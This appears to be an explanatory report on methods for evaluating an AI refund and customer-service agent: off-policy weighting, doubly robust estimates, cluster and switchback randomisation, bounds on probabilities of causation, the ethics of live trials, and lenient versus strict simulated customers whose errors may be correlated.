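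Later work combines weighting with predictions. Predictions tend to be biased, and weighted estimates vary a great deal from sample to sample, as *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) explains. A doubly robust estimate starts with a predicted outcome for every case, then uses the weighted cases to correct the prediction's average error. It is accurate if either the predictions or the probabilities are good. This gives the overseer a sound way to use a simulated customer. Suppose the simulation predicts success in 85.5% of cases after a photo request, but only 70 of the 100 real requests succeed. The corrected estimate is

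0.855 + (70 − 85.5) / (0.1 × 1,000) = 0.70

Correcting the simulation against the real cases has removed its average error. If the simulation also predicts which customers are likely to give up, the corrected estimate will be more precise than one from the real cases alone.

### Known probabilities and actions that someone has tried

Weighting requires the probability of each logged action. A language model's probabilities are hard to recover afterwards, because the model can word the same request for a photo in countless ways. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the exact probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of every text that the harness would translate into it, which nobody can compute, so researchers use approximations. Researchers had to reconstruct the probabilities from the log in a small pilot of an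 AI health coach (*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, 2025). Their estimates for the coach's choice of tool were off by about 16 percentage points on average. With an error of that size, an action whose true probability is 0.1 could be estimated at 0.26, and each success would then count for about four cases instead of ten. The shop avoids the problem by having the harness make the random choice and record its probability.

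The agent must also have tried the action in every kind of case that the question covers. If it never asks for photos of items worth more than £200, no amount of logged data will show how those customers would have responded. Actions that the agent rarely takes cause a milder form of the same problem. If it takes an action with a probability of 0.01, a single success counts for 100 cases, so the estimate can depend on a handful of customers. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) shows that the estimate's variance depends mainly on how closely the rule under test resembles the one that produced the log.

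Long tasks make this worse because the probabilities multiply. If a new rule governs ten choices and the logged agent had an even chance of matching it at each, only about one run in 1,000 would match throughout. The health coach researchers therefore evaluated single turns and did not claim an unbiased estimate of the long-term result. The shop's trial is manageable because it randomises only one decision, after which the agent continues as usual.

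### Randomising whole groups

The calculations so far also assume no interference, meaning that one customer's treatment does not change another's outcome. The refund trial may violate this assumption. While the agent asks only one customer in ten for a photo, someone with an invented claim has a 90% chance of getting paid without proof. Asking every customer might deter such claims altogether, but the trial would not show this, because word of the shop's easy refunds reaches customers in both groups.

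The shop can reduce the problem by randomising whole groups that have little contact with one another. For example, it could ask every customer in some countries for a photo and no customers in others, then compare the countries.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied a customer-service trial at Alibaba that shows why it matters whether a trial randomises workers or single chats. Alibaba randomly gave 302 of 647 workers an AI agent that handled their simpler chats under supervision, while the rest worked without it. Customer ratings fell by 0.412 on a five-point scale for the simpler chats. They rose by 0.091 for the chats these workers still handled themselves, apparently because the workers had more attention to spare. If Alibaba had randomised single chats instead, workers would have had more attention for the comparison chats too,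 and the trial would have missed part of the agent's effect.

Randomising by group costs precision, because members of a group tend to have similar outcomes. If the shop has 20 groups of 50 claims and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.05, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45

so 1,000 claims are worth only about 290 independent ones.

If there are too few separate groups, the shop can randomise blocks of time instead, which is called a switchback experiment. A random draw each week might decide whether the agent asks every customer for a photo or none of them. *Double Machine Learning for Causal Inference under Shared-State Interference* (2025) explains that each block must last longer than one case can influence later ones, so that some cases are influenced only by cases with the same treatment. If a backlog of photos takes two days to clear, the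 shop can ignore data from the first two days of each week. A reputation for easy refunds lasts much longer, so comparing separate countries would be better for studying false claims.

Tannenbaum's trial randomised individual visitors, so visitors in one group could still affect results in the other. Its sites included hotels, where a guest who books the last room after talking to the agent prevents someone in the group without an agent from booking it. That would make the agent appear to add more revenue than it does.

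### What an average says about one past case

Suppose the trial is large enough to show that paying at once (A) succeeds in 60% of cases and asking for a photo (B) in 70%. The overseer then looks back at a claim where the agent paid at once and the result was bad, and wants to know whether asking for a photo would have led to a good result. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) describes this as a question about the causes of effects, whereas trials measure the effects of causes.

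The trial shows how often each action succeeds, but not how often both succeed in the same case. Out of 100 cases, A fails in 40 and B (asking) fails in 30. If all 30 of B's failures are among A's 40, asking would have prevented the other 10, or 25% of A's failures. This is the minimum, because B fails in only 30 cases. If B's failures are all in cases where A succeeds, asking would have prevented all 40 of A's failures.

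| In 100 cases | Fewest rescues | Most rescues |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 60 | 30 |
| Only A succeeds | 0 | 30 |
| Only B succeeds | 10 | 40 |
| Both fail | 30 | 0 |

Both columns fit the trial perfectly, so a larger trial would not help. In general, with *a* and *b* as the success rates of A and B, the share of A's failures that B would have rescued lies between

max(0, b − a) / (1 − a) and min(b, 1 − a) / (1 − a)

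which here gives 0.10 / 0.40 = 25% and 0.40 / 0.40 = 100%. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove that nobody can narrow these bounds without further assumptions or data. The last column also contains a warning. Although B is better on average, asking for a photo might have spoiled half of the cases in which paying at once succeeded.

Tian and Pearl show that the range reduces to a single number if B never fails where A would have succeeded. The first column must then be the correct one, and the answer is exactly 25%. This assumption is implausible for photo requests, because some honest customers who would have accepted an immediate refund will give up when asked for a photo.

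*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows that information about the case is a safer way to narrow the range. Suppose half of the claims concern visible damage, such as a cracked shade, and half hidden faults that no photo can show, such as a flickering light.

| Type of claim | A succeeds | B succeeds | Share of A's failures that B would have rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
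| Visible damage | 40% | 90% | 83% to 100% |
| Hidden fault | 80% | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| All claims | 60% | 70% | 62.5% to 100% |

If the past claim was for a cracked shade, the overseer can now say that asking would probably have saved it, but if it was for a flickering light, the overseer still knows nothing about whether asking would have helped. *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (2026) reports that knowing the steps between action and outcome, such as whether a photo arrived, can also tighten the bounds.

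Records of what the agent chose on its own may also help. Suppose that before the trial it asked in half of similar cases and paid at once in the other half, succeeding half the time with each. The trial shows that always asking would have raised its overall success rate from 50% to 70%. In 100 cases, the 20 extra successes can come only from the 50 in which the agent paid at once, and only 25 of those failed. Asking would therefore have rescued at least 20 of the 25, or 80%. The agent's choices are informative here because it did worse than it would have under either fixed rule, always asking or always paying at once.

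### Actions that nobody should assign at random

A live trial is fair to customers only if a responsible person could accept either action in every case the trial includes. Asking for a photo passes this test for most customers. Deleting a customer's only copy of their photographs fails it, however low the probability of deletion. With a probability of 0.01, a trial of 1,000 cases would still destroy about ten customers' photographs. No one could justify sending malicious code to randomly chosen software maintainers to see how they respond, either.

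Even acceptable actions need limits. Tannenbaum obtained written consent from the owners of the websites, excluded shops that sell age-restricted products, and did not let the agent recommend investments. The trial also set safety margins in advance for returns, unsupported product claims and complaints. However, the consent did not come from the visitors whose purchases the agent was trying to influence.

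Supervision does not fully protect customers either. At Alibaba, workers took over some chats after software detected that a customer was frustrated with the AI agent. Ratings for these chats were 0.928 points lower than for similar chats that people had handled throughout, and customers were 6 percentage points more likely to return with the same problem. Part of this gap may arise because the chats that workers took over were selected for upset customers and the comparison chats were not. The gap is still a good reason to decide before a trial which results would end it early.

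The shop could exempt customers who say they have no camera or who urgently need the money. The trial would provide no evidence about how photo requests affect those customers, because none of them could receive one. When an action is too harmful to try, the overseer has to use stand-ins instead.

### A lenient and a strict stand-in

When no stand-in is accurate, the overseer can use several that err in different directions and see whether the conclusion changes. In the earlier example, paying at once gets the refund right in 75% of cases. Asking for a photo gets it right in 90% of cases if the customer sends one, and never if the customer doesn't.

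| Simulated customer | Sends a photo | Success after asking | Asking minus paying at once, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 85.5% | +10.5 |
| Strict | 60% | 54% | −21 |

Asking is not better with both customers, so the conclusion does not hold, but the overseer now knows that it depends on how many customers send a photo. Asking is better only if more than 0.75 / 0.90 ≈ 83% of them do, and the shop can measure that share with a modest number of real requests. If the strict customer had sent a photo 85% of the time, asking would have been better with both, and the exact share would not have mattered.

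Published comparisons of this kind have had mixed results. Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, tested assistants that offer help without being asked and found that their ranking stayed the same when a different model played the user. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sell More, Play Less*, scored 15 models as salespeople with two simulated customers, one of them trained on sales conversations. According to Tannenbaum, the two sets of scores for the English scenarios had a correlation of only 0.24. Testing with just one of those customers would not have revealed that the ranking depended on which one was used.

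If replays with a lenient and a strict simulated customer give the same result, that result is conclusive for real customers only if they fall between the two in every respect that affects it. For example, the two simulated customers may differ in patience but both have a lamp that really is damaged, so the matching results are not evidence about customers who make false claims.

Stand-ins built from language models are especially likely to share faults. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a much smaller test in which all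 four models got the same six of 46 questions wrong. Exam questions are only indirect evidence about simulated customers, but Chen found the same excess interest in buying when models from two companies simulated the matchmaking customers.

Suppose each of two stand-ins favors the wrong action 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong in 0.04 / 0.68 ≈ 6% of cases. If they are always wrong in the same cases, they still agree on the wrong action 20% of the time, so the second stand-in adds no information.

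Routine checks may not reveal a shared fault. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten faults in simulated users, and three existing sets of tests each caught five or six. None of the three caught simulated users instructed to favor one agent, although this fault changed the agents' scores and ranks. The researchers' own tests caught all ten, but they designed them after seeing what the others missed. A few real cases are a better check. If 70 of 100 real customers send a photo, two simulated customers who send one 90% and 95% of the time are both wrong, even though they nearly agree.
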